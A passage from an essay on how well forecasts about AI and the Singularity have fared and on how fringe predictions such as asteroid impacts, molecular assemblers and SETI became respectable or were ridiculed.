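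Experts made 62 of the predictions, and journalists, writers and amateurs made the other 33. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart. They most often put AI about twenty years away, with 21 of their predictions (34%) falling 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise helped. They had expected this, because people become good at judgements when they make them often and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had that feedback.

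They also tested the claim behind the "rapture of the nerds" joke, that enthusiasts always expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The claim was false. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a re-analysis of the same data, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far away they thought AI was.

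AI Impacts kept only 65 predictions after removing duplicates, summaries of surveys, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. It also interpreted vague statements differently from Armstrong, whose rule dates "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers may have meant the same thing. AI Impacts recorded the year by which a speaker implied that AI was more likely than not.

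On this reading, the median date in predictions made since 2000 was 2033 among researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers. People who made public statements tended to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. Presumably people with exciting views are more likely to announce them, so anyone who judges a field by its published predictions will overestimate how excitable its researchers are.

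Most of the predictions in the study's database have not yet failed, since their median date was 2030, though the study is often used to show that AI experts cannot forecast AI. If experts disagree by fifty years, most of them must be wrong, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of a date. But the study cannot show which experts are wrong, or that they are all wrong in the same direction.

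### How Kurzweil did

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of predictions made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many of the predictions were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it is unclear how reliable they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. The judges scoring a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 had two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and they seldom had much reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Without a record of what an ordinary person would have guessed at the time, we cannot tell whether a correct forecast was impressive.

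Kurzweil gave dates for his forecasts, describing life in 2009 and 2019 in detail in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the description of 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers mark them. Volunteers on the website Youtopia marked them separately. The instructions allowed two extra years for a statement to come true but gave Kurzweil no benefit of the doubt for ambiguity. A statement counted as a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it, but trivial predictions still earned full marks.

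For *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, 34 volunteers marked 105 statements. Under its instructions, a forecast of a pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a forecast of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. The volunteers also had to ignore the effects of Covid, which had just made remote meetings normal for reasons that Kurzweil had not foreseen. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages in the last row below.

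| Who marked the statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil gave himself much higher marks for his 2009 predictions, 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. He may have known of products the volunteers had not heard of, and he divided his text into predictions differently. But he had the most to gain from a generous reading. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself.

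The percentages depend on how one splits the text into separate statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil half marks even though the only interesting part of the forecast had failed. Many of the statements also depended on one another, so someone who is wrong about the speed of chips will be wrong about a dozen things that need fast chips.

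A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were worst on hardware and biology. Chips made of carbon nanotubes, for instance, had not arrived. He did better on software, including speech recognition and machine translation, which had become good only in the previous few years. If the commenter is right, Kurzweil's overall score understates how well he foresaw AI. But his 2045 date for the Singularity depends on computing power, and in most of his other misses he expected too much too soon.

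### Marking the sceptics

Sceptics should meet the same standard: a clear claim, a date, no credit for vagueness, and someone else to judge the result. Many made no prediction that anyone can check. Searle's argument that a machine could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything is compatible with every possible benchmark result. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible because a machine could not see the truth of a certain self-referential sentence. Armstrong and Sotala suggest replacing this with the testable claim that self-reference will cause programmers some trouble. That may well be true, but someone could accept it and still expect superintelligence.

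*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same tools to forecasters and sceptics, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In the 1960s Dreyfus argued that the AI programs of his day, which followed explicit rules, would soon run into trouble because people rely on skills they cannot put into rules. He was largely right about those programs, at a time when many of the people writing them expected rapid success. He should not get credit for every later disappointment, though, and his success is not evidence about systems that learn from examples.

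The roboticist Rodney Brooks offers a better model for sceptics. In January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run until 2050. He began grading them every year with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He grades his own work, as Kurzweil did, but the dates let others check him. Few critics of the Singularity have made forecasts that others can check. Modis did when he suggested that internet use would level off at about 72%, which was too low.

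A sceptic can also get a high score just by saying no. Someone who had rejected all 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 would have been right about two-thirds of them without knowing anything about technology. The logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes, is fairer. Leave out the undecided statements, and about 26% of the rest were true. Suppose that four people had each given every statement the same probability:

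| Probability given to each statement | Average score (zero is perfect) |
|---|---|
| 90% | −1.72 |
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 10% | −0.68 |
| 26% | −0.58 |

The believer scores terribly, but the scoffer, who gave each statement a 10% chance, scores only slightly better than the person who answered 50% every time. The best score goes to someone who expected about a quarter of the statements to come true. To do better, a forecaster would have to know which ones, and ridiculing them all doesn't help with that.

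### A tournament with sceptics in it

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, gave sceptics and worriers the same test in a tournament with 169 people between June and October 2022. About half were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure, in which people first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then argued with the other group. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments.

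In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki. Those two forecasts can't be checked yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have come due, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

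Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, though both groups were surprised. The same summary on Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters, the more sceptical group, had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. But these questions are not independent, and most of the misses could come from a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

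In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began a contest to forecast scores on benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems. One of them, MATH, consists of difficult mathematics questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual MATH score was at the extreme upper end of what forecasters had thought possible. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, were the best calibrated, and a group of superforecasters was the furthest off. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also describes repeated underestimates, but says that experts were further off than forecasters.

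In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) launched a standing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence: AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

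The experts on this panel may be repeating the mistake of 2021. But they could underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about 2050, if the last few abilities turn out to be much harder to achieve than high test scores. The panel's record so far is a good reason to move its dates somewhat earlier, though we can't tell from it how much earlier.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters have expected AI to progress faster than it has. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which machines take over AI research during 2027 and soon become superintelligent. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly two-thirds of the pace in the story. At that rate, a development it expected in two years would take three.

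The authors graded their own forecast, but they had little to gain from reporting that they had predicted progress too early. Some of them had thought later dates more likely from the start, because the most vivid scenario need not be the typical one. The story's timetable was wrong, but a fair comparison also has to include critics who expected AI to stall in 2025, and they were further from the truth.

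Yudkowsky's record is longer and more awkward. Garfinkel (2022) collected examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, after Yudkowsky had announced that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. They include two failed predictions. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the world would arrive no later than 2010. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

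Garfinkel also criticises Yudkowsky's position in a 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having a deep insight and writing an AI that could improve its own code without much computing power. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and how much a machine would have to learn. AI companies have since spent enormous sums on computers and data, so Hanson's side looks better. Yudkowsky also suggested that once such an AI had nanotechnology, economic output might rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. That is about 66 doublings, which would take more than ten years even in Hanson's next jump in growth, when output would double every eight to twelve weeks.

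Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a full review would reflect better on Yudkowsky. Such examples can't show how often Yudkowsky was wrong, just as a list of experts who scoffed at rockets and reactors can't show how often experts are wrong. Readers also objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his writing from that period, that anyone who breaks new ground will have some bad misses, and that people with spotless records have often just avoided bold claims. A fair tally would also have to include Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, which he was making long before most researchers took the danger seriously.

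The review is still useful because the failed forecasts resemble the current one. In each case Yudkowsky was very confident that a new technology would soon transform or destroy the world. A few cases like that are enough to make a reader discount his certainty, but they don't show that AI is safe.

### A person, a method and a claim

People use track records to decide whether a person is reliable, whether a method is reliable, and whether a particular claim is true. Evidence on one of these questions can be almost no help in answering the others.

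We can use a person's record to judge how much to trust their word. Suppose a claim has a 5% chance of being true, and a forecaster with a good record is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Her endorsement raises the probability to about 17%. If a forecaster with a bad record is equally likely to endorse the claim whether it is true or false, his endorsement leaves the probability at 5%. It would lower the probability only if he were more likely to endorse false claims than true ones. A record also applies only to similar questions. According to Muehlhauser, most of the questions in the project that made superforecasters famous had horizons of one to six months.

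A forecasting method can be reliable even when the people who use it are not. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) mentions a long study of political forecasting in which simple statistical extrapolation beat the experts. It adds that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular, even though nobody can foresee individual breakthroughs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is a large amount of ordinary work, from insight. People can predict fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will solve a famous problem. A forecast of human-level AI based on a hardware trend is therefore trustworthy only if getting there needs no new ideas, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out that part of the argument.

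Extrapolation works as long as the process behind a trend stays the same. An intelligence explosion would change that process, because machines would replace the people who do the research. So the good record of trend lines does little to support either a believer who extends the curve of computing power to 2045 or an economist who extends 2% growth to 2100.

A missed date only somewhat lowers the chance that the predicted event will ever happen. To learn more about whether a claim is true, we need evidence that would look different if it were false.

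### Why test scores settle so little

Rapid progress on benchmarks looks like the right kind of evidence, and it has proved some people wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a test on which scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, leading many to expect years of slow progress. The test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, had verified scores of about 98%, so anyone who had said that machines would not solve such puzzles this decade was wrong.

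But someone can expect machines to ace every test and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion, as Walsh does. Say that progress this fast had a 90% chance of happening if an explosion is coming and a 70% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, and someone who had thought an explosion 10% likely should move to

(1/9) × (0.9 / 0.7) = 1/7, or odds of 1 to 7, which is 12.5%.

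The ratio is so close to 1 because a benchmark measures what a system can do, while the dispute is about how much each improvement speeds up the next one. A test score could double because a company spent ten times as much on computers, which would not be evidence of a feedback loop. Scores also stop at 100%, so they cannot show whether progress beyond that point is speeding up or slowing down. High scores are much better evidence for earlier dates and for the claim lower on the ladder that machines can match people intellectually.

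In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI looked for events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Even if each new benchmark result were 1.3 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming, that would take about twenty independent results, and benchmark scores are not usually independent because they tend to rise together.

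## How researchers decide which forecasts are respectable

Few researchers have time to work through arguments outside their own field, so they usually judge a strange forecast by who takes it seriously, which journals print it and who funds work on it. A forecast can gain or lose this support without anyone learning anything new about whether it is true.

### Drawing the edge of science

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Gieryn studied how scientists persuade the public that some activities are science and others are not. He called this boundary-work. In his account, scientists attribute selected qualities to science and use them to exclude a rival.

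One of Gieryn's examples is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for scientific jobs and funding in Victorian Britain. The clergy had more authority than scientists, so when Tyndall compared science with religion, he described science as practical and based on observed facts. Engineers had built the railways and telegraphs with little help from scientists, so when he compared science with engineering, he described science as theoretical and pursued for its own sake. Gieryn doesn't think Tyndall was being dishonest, because science has all these qualities, but Tyndall stressed whichever ones helped him against each opponent.

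Gieryn's other main example is phrenology, the theory that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character. George Combe was its leading champion in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, and the city's anatomists wanted to keep him out of science. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would "stake his reputation" on phrenology. Combe answered that the anatomists could not judge fairly because most had already expressed contempt for it. He failed to get a chair at the university, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed his subject, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Gieryn thinks the anatomists were partly protecting their own reputations and jobs.

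But Hamilton also tested the theory. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controls sexual activity and is larger in men. Hamilton's measurements indicated the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The measurements and Combe's evasive reply were good reasons to doubt phrenology, unlike the closed lecture halls. Physiologists later adopted some of its underlying ideas, so the boundary did not neatly separate true claims from false ones.

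In his later book *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn found no criteria that always distinguish science from everything else. If he is right, a critic who calls a forecast unscientific still has to say what is wrong with it, as the astronomers could with Velikovsky's claims.

### The risk of speaking first

An Edinburgh anatomist who privately thought Combe had a point would have been unwise to accept Hamilton's challenge. When people stay silent for this sort of reason, they seem to agree that the idea is worthless.

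Suppose ten researchers all think a mocked forecast deserves study. Anna will say so whatever the others do. Ben will say so if one other person has, Carla if two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Anna speaks, then Ben, then Carla, and soon all ten have spoken. But if Anna has a grant application pending and decides to wait for one other person, nobody speaks. All ten still think the forecast deserves study, and only Anna's willingness to speak first has changed, but an outsider would conclude that the field had no interest in the forecast.

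It is hard to say how often this happens, because people who keep quiet leave no record and the published cases come mostly from those who spoke up. In 1988 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison offered a conference on mass extinctions a short paper about the present danger from asteroids. The organisers turned it down, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the distant past, but allowed a poster after an appeal. According to Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998), *Science* then rejected their full article without sending it to reviewers and never satisfactorily explained why. *Nature* published it in 1994.

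These refusals are consistent with a bias against novel research, but they are far from proving one. *Science* rejects most of the papers it receives, and Chapman is not a neutral judge of his own. To test for bias, someone would have to fund a large random sample of proposals and check whether the unusual ones did better than their scores predicted. Showing that reviewers give unusual proposals lower scores would not be enough, because those proposals may be worse on average.

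### Promises that attract money

While ridicule drives people away from an idea, promises attract them to it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that many ventures in science and technology depend on expectations to keep going. Expectations are especially important before there is a product to sell, when investors have to keep funding something nobody has shown to be useful.

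Their work belongs to a field introduced by a 2006 journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues). Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the editorial, has described how a promise can turn into a requirement. When someone says that a technology will be important, a few laboratories start working on it. Other laboratories and governments join in because they fear falling behind, which makes the technology more likely to arrive. Moore's law worked partly like this, because chip companies planned their research around the expected doubling and assumed that their competitors were doing the same. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* adds that such predictions circulate informally all the time, outside the official studies of the future that governments commission.

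A promise can therefore raise the probability of the thing promised, but only up to a point. Suppose that a new kind of machine has a 50% chance of being physically possible. If it is possible, ten laboratories have a 20% chance of building it by 2050 and a hundred laboratories have an 80% chance. Then excitement that brings in the other ninety laboratories raises the chance of success from

0.5 × 0.2 = 10% to 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

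Excitement could not raise the chance of the machine being built above 50%, because enthusiasm cannot make an impossible machine possible. Ridicule could push the chance back down to 10%, and the mockers would then probably look right. By contrast, what people say about an asteroid does not affect whether it hits, unless they take the forecast seriously enough to deflect the asteroid.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from case histories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hype from the effect of merit. Investors may have put in money because of the promises, or because they recognised a good idea that they would have funded anyway.

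### Who feels certain

The sociologist MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that it is an oversimplification to expect the people who build a technology to trust it most. His best-known case is the guidance of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions had gone into them, and had doubts. Officials who only used the figures were more confident. People committed to a competing weapon, such as bomber aircraft, had the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty, the confident users form a trough between the two doubtful groups.

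Collins and Pinch observe in *The Golem at Large* that people with more direct experience of a technical dispute are often less sure who is right. Outsiders hear a simplified account that makes the conclusion look inevitable.

MacKenzie's curve is a schematic drawing, not a measured relationship. It also seems to combine how close people are to the work with which side they are on, although someone who prefers bombers may still know a great deal about missiles. It would therefore be a mistake to use the curve as a formula for correcting anyone's opinion. But it does give a reason not to assume that a confident salesman knows more than a hesitant engineer, and to ask how outside critics became so certain, particularly when they favour a rival project.

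### Asteroids: from giggles to telescopes

Astronomers described the danger from asteroids decades before the subject became respectable. In 1941 Fletcher Watson of Harvard wrote about what would happen if an asteroid a few miles wide struck the Earth. The Nobel laureate Harold Urey suggested in 1973 that impacts might explain mass extinctions. Hardly anyone followed up on this work, although by Chapman's account later estimates of the danger were not fundamentally different from the early ones.

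The evidence improved first. Moon rocks from the Apollo missions let researchers date the lunar surface and work out how often craters form. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and their colleagues reported that Italian rock from the time the dinosaurs died out contained a layer of iridium, a metal more common in meteorites than in the Earth's crust. They argued that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had killed the dinosaurs. In 1991 geologists recognised a huge buried crater in Mexico as the likely site. By then astronomers could estimate that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, or a one in a thousand chance per century.

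In 1981, a workshop at Snowmass, Colorado, had compared this risk with other natural hazards, but its report never came out. Some people suspected that NASA had suppressed it because it discussed nuclear weapons in space. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

In 1990 a congressional committee asked NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to stop one. Morrison chaired the group on finding them, which proposed six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years the telescopes would find about three-quarters of the dangerous objects. If none of these was on course to hit the Earth, the remaining risk would be a quarter of what people had feared. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued for further study on much the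 same grounds, since refining the estimates would cost little and a collision with an object 1.5 kilometres wide would probably kill more than a billion people.

The January 1992 meeting on how to stop an asteroid, held at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, did the subject a lot of harm. Morrison recalls in a memoir of the physicist Edward Teller (Morrison 2003) that the weapons scientists relied on a report by Teller's protégé Lowell Wood, who claimed that objects only four metres wide reached the ground and killed hundreds of people a year. Morrison and Shoemaker explained that such objects break up in the atmosphere. Nobody asked them a question, and speaker after speaker described ways of shooting the objects down. Some of the astronomers noticed that the objects were about the size of a Soviet missile. The astronomers were closest to the data and at least as certain as Wood,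 so being close to the data does not always make people doubtful.

Journalists were more suspicious because the organisers had kept them out. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" People in the field called this sort of reaction the "giggle factor". The jokes raised the fair question of whether weapons designers were looking for work after the Cold War, but they also made NASA reluctant to deal with the subject. It printed few copies of the two reports and did not publicise them. The official in charge, Wesley Huntress, thought the asteroid search competed with the basic research he preferred.

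In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, visible through small telescopes. Congress asked for a new plan before the last fragment had hit. Yet a year later NASA, citing its budget, advised against starting the survey, and Congress held no hearings on the plan. Interest returned in 1998, when astronomers announced a small chance of an impact in 2028 and withdrew the claim a day later, just before two films about impacts came out. By then NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years.

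Ridicule continued after the collision with Jupiter. The Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*, from about 2000, reports that American astronomers were still complaining about the giggle factor and that NASA was spending only $2 million a year on the search. Astronomers had charted about 60% of the large asteroids by 2004 (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Haddaji (2019) describes planetary defence as a fairly recent field whose first official offices opened only in the late 2010s.

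Astronomers now discuss asteroid impacts with little embarrassment, even when the odds change quickly. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin (2026), in *Enabling planetary defense*, report that an asteroid discovered in December 2024 at first seemed to have a 1.3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Milligan (2025), in *Why we are so scared of space*, reports that the estimate had fallen to around 0.001% by March 2025. The field is now respectable, but it still contains errors. Boslough (2026), in *Preventing and Correcting Spread of Misinformation About Near‐Earth Objects*, warns of exaggerated claims and of myths that persist even among scientists.

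Mellor (2007), in *Colliding Worlds*, takes a much darker view of how the subject became respectable. She argues that asteroid researchers helped to legitimise weapons in space, because a story about a threat from the sky seems to call for a technological rescue. Some evidence supports her. The astronomers kept meeting the weapons scientists, Morrison wrote a chapter with Teller, and by 1998 telescopes with military backing were finding most of the new objects. But when Teller wanted to practise deflecting real asteroids with nuclear explosives, nearly everyone else at a 1993 meeting in Sicily opposed him, including a US Air Force colonel who had organised the meeting. Sagan feared that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If Mellor is right, the public should be wary of what the researchers recommend, but the craters would still be evidence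 that impacts happen.

### Assemblers: the field grew and its prophet left

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made nanotechnology famous in the 1980s. He imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would assemble other molecules piece by piece and could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. In 1991 the US National Science Foundation began its first programme devoted to science at this scale, with about $6 million, according to Bennett and Sarewitz. A national initiative followed about nine years later. It mostly funded chemistry and materials research that had little to do with assemblers.

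The New Atlantis (2004) notes the awkward fact that politicians had something like Drexler's factories in mind when they discussed what nanotechnology might do for industry, while the industry's own spokesman dismissed his ideas as fantasies and offered more modest products such as stain-resistant trousers. The promise of Drexler's factories seems to have helped raise money for people who rejected his ideas.

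Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In a December 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would not fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build molecules precisely. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water, which limits what it can make. Drexler said his machines would bring reactive molecules together mechanically, without water. Smalley thought this ignored real chemistry, and complained that Drexler had frightened children.

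Apart from the remark about children, this was a proper dispute about a mechanism. The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, held that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. But an idea that has survived its critics may still be unworkable, and Drexler had no working assembler. Otávio Bueno asked in the title of a 2004 article in the journal Techné whether the two men's ideas were incommensurable, meaning that they had no common standard for settling the dispute.

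Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, add that the magazine helped shape the debate it hosted. On their reading, the science media did their own boundary-work by reducing a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposed views, which drew an audience and influenced policy and research. A reader could conclude that assemblers would either arrive soon or never be built. Funding also depended on what counted as nanotechnology, so researchers with ordinary projects had a reason to distance themselves from Drexler whether or not he was right.

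Nobody has since built a general-purpose assembler, which is some evidence against him. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people tried. Suppose that in 2003 assemblers seemed 50% likely to be possible. Suppose also that, if they are possible, a few researchers would have had a 5% chance of building one by now, and a large programme a 60% chance. Failure by the few researchers would lower the 50% only to about 49%, while failure by the large programme would lower it to about 29%.

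### Listening for aliens

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, had support from scientists and government officials when Congress stopped it. In 1959 two physicists suggested in a leading journal that astronomers look for artificial radio signals, and the astronomer Frank Drake carried out the first search soon afterwards. NASA planned a five-year programme to begin in 1979. Its supporters, according to Cosmic Search's *Let's Get SETI Through Congress*, included the president's science adviser, the White House budget office and the authorising committees of both houses, but the committees that control spending removed it entirely.

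NASA began a full search for signals from other stars on Columbus Day in 1992, and Congress cancelled it within a year. Veggeberg reports in *NASA Search for Extraterrestrials Faces Uncertain Funding Future* that congressional staff said the project's "giggle factor" made it an easy target, and that politicians could get their names in print by joking about little green men. Senator Richard Bryan, who led the final effort to cancel the search, hoped that his amendment would end "Martian hunting season at the taxpayer's expense", as quoted in Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again*. His joke misdescribed the project, which was not looking for Martians.

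Ridicule probably made SETI easier to cut, but the search also employed few people in any powerful politician's district, as the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Intelligent Life in the Cosmos* notes. A project could also lose its money without being ridiculed. In the same autumn, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. The American Institute of Physics quotes one of the collider's leading opponents in the House, who called it "good science" that the country could not afford.

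Private donors kept the search going. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they had already given $4.4 million of the $7.3 million that the SETI Institute, a non-profit in California, needed to run the renamed Project Phoenix until the middle of the following year. The institute also did respectable work on related subjects such as the origins of life. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2019) examined the institute's NASA-funded work and found that the institute was meeting its obligations and supporting the agency's scientific goals. NASA now says that it remains very interested in signs of technology on other worlds, which it calls technosignatures, a term that covers much of the old idea and is harder to joke about.

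The silence so far is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that astronomers check 1,000 stars for signals strong enough to detect. If one star in a thousand had a suitable transmitter, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If only one star in a million had one, the chance would be about 0.1%. So finding nothing counts noticeably against the first possibility but hardly at all against the second. Senator Bryan complained that NASA had not yet caught a single little green man, but the search had just begun.

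### What separated them

Five differences might explain why asteroids became respectable, assemblers did not, and SETI survived outside the government.

| | Asteroid impact | Molecular assemblers | SETI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | How often objects of each size hit | None that both sides accepted | Stars searched, but not the chance of success |
| Visible event | A comet hit Jupiter in 1994 | None | None |
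| Respected sponsors | Congress, some astronomers, the military | Some politicians, but leading chemists opposed it | Science advisers, NASA, private donors |
| Tractable first task | List the large asteroids | Disputed | Listen to nearby stars |
| Rivals for the same funds | Basic planetary science | Chemistry and materials research | Other federal programmes |

Three cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most, but they rule out some simple answers. SETI lost public funding despite having eminent sponsors and an obvious first task, so these were not enough to keep it. All three had rivals for funds, so rivalry alone cannot explain why only one became respectable.

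Of the features that make a forecast respectable, a measurable quantity is the one most connected to truth. Astronomers could count craters and asteroids, and the results could have shown that the danger from impacts was negligible, whereas nobody had a way to count civilisations with radio transmitters. But even a very precise measurement only helps if it bears on the claim.

The collision with Jupiter raised the forecast's status much more than its estimated probability. Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often than Earth, and astronomers already had good estimates of the rate for Earth. They did learn something about the effects, because the marks were so large. Most of the public mainly learned that such collisions still happen, which specialists already knew.

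A tractable first task gives researchers a reason to study a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. Researchers who can start work may later find evidence for or against it. The survey of large asteroids has been useful for this reason, since each object found to be harmless lowers the remaining risk.

A sponsor's or expert's support is evidence for a claim only if they examined it and might have rejected it. Smalley's objections about fingers and water deserve weight because he knew chemistry and said what he thought was wrong. His Nobel Prize gives a reader some reason to trust him on chemistry, but it doesn't show that Drexler's reply is wrong. A donor who has always wanted to hear from aliens would probably have paid for a search for them whatever its prospects, so the donation is little evidence that the search will succeed.

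Competition for funding affects only a forecast's status, unless the competitors also offer an argument against the forecast. Huntress may have been right that basic research was a better use of NASA's money, but even if he was, an impact was no less likely.

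## The Singularity's standing among researchers, 1965 to 2026

Like the asteroid threat, the intelligence explosion has moved from the margins towards respectability, though researchers had no physical evidence comparable to impact craters. For decades after Good described it in 1965, few academics discussed it. In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted it and wanted to reassure the public. In 2026 one of that panel's two chairs signed a paper urging governments to prepare for it. New evidence might explain the change, but so might money, company interests or effective campaigning. How much we should trust the new opinion depends on which of these produced it.

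### Decades of neglect

Alan Turing seems to have expected a cold reception for this kind of idea, since he subtitled a 1951 paper on intelligent machinery "a heretical theory". For a long time novelists were more interested than scientists. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a symposium on Chalmers's article mentions a 1932 story by John Campbell and a 1956 story by Isaac Asimov, both older than Good's paper. The academic exceptions he takes from Chalmers are works by Hans Moravec, Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter and Hanson, the earliest from 1988.

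Neglect is even harder to interpret than mockery, because people who ignore an idea don't have to say anything about it. Good's readers may have found a mistake in his argument, or they may have liked it but not known what to do next. Computers in 1970 could design very little, so even a researcher who fully accepted his argument would have had nothing to measure, whether or not Good was right.

### The panel that doubted it

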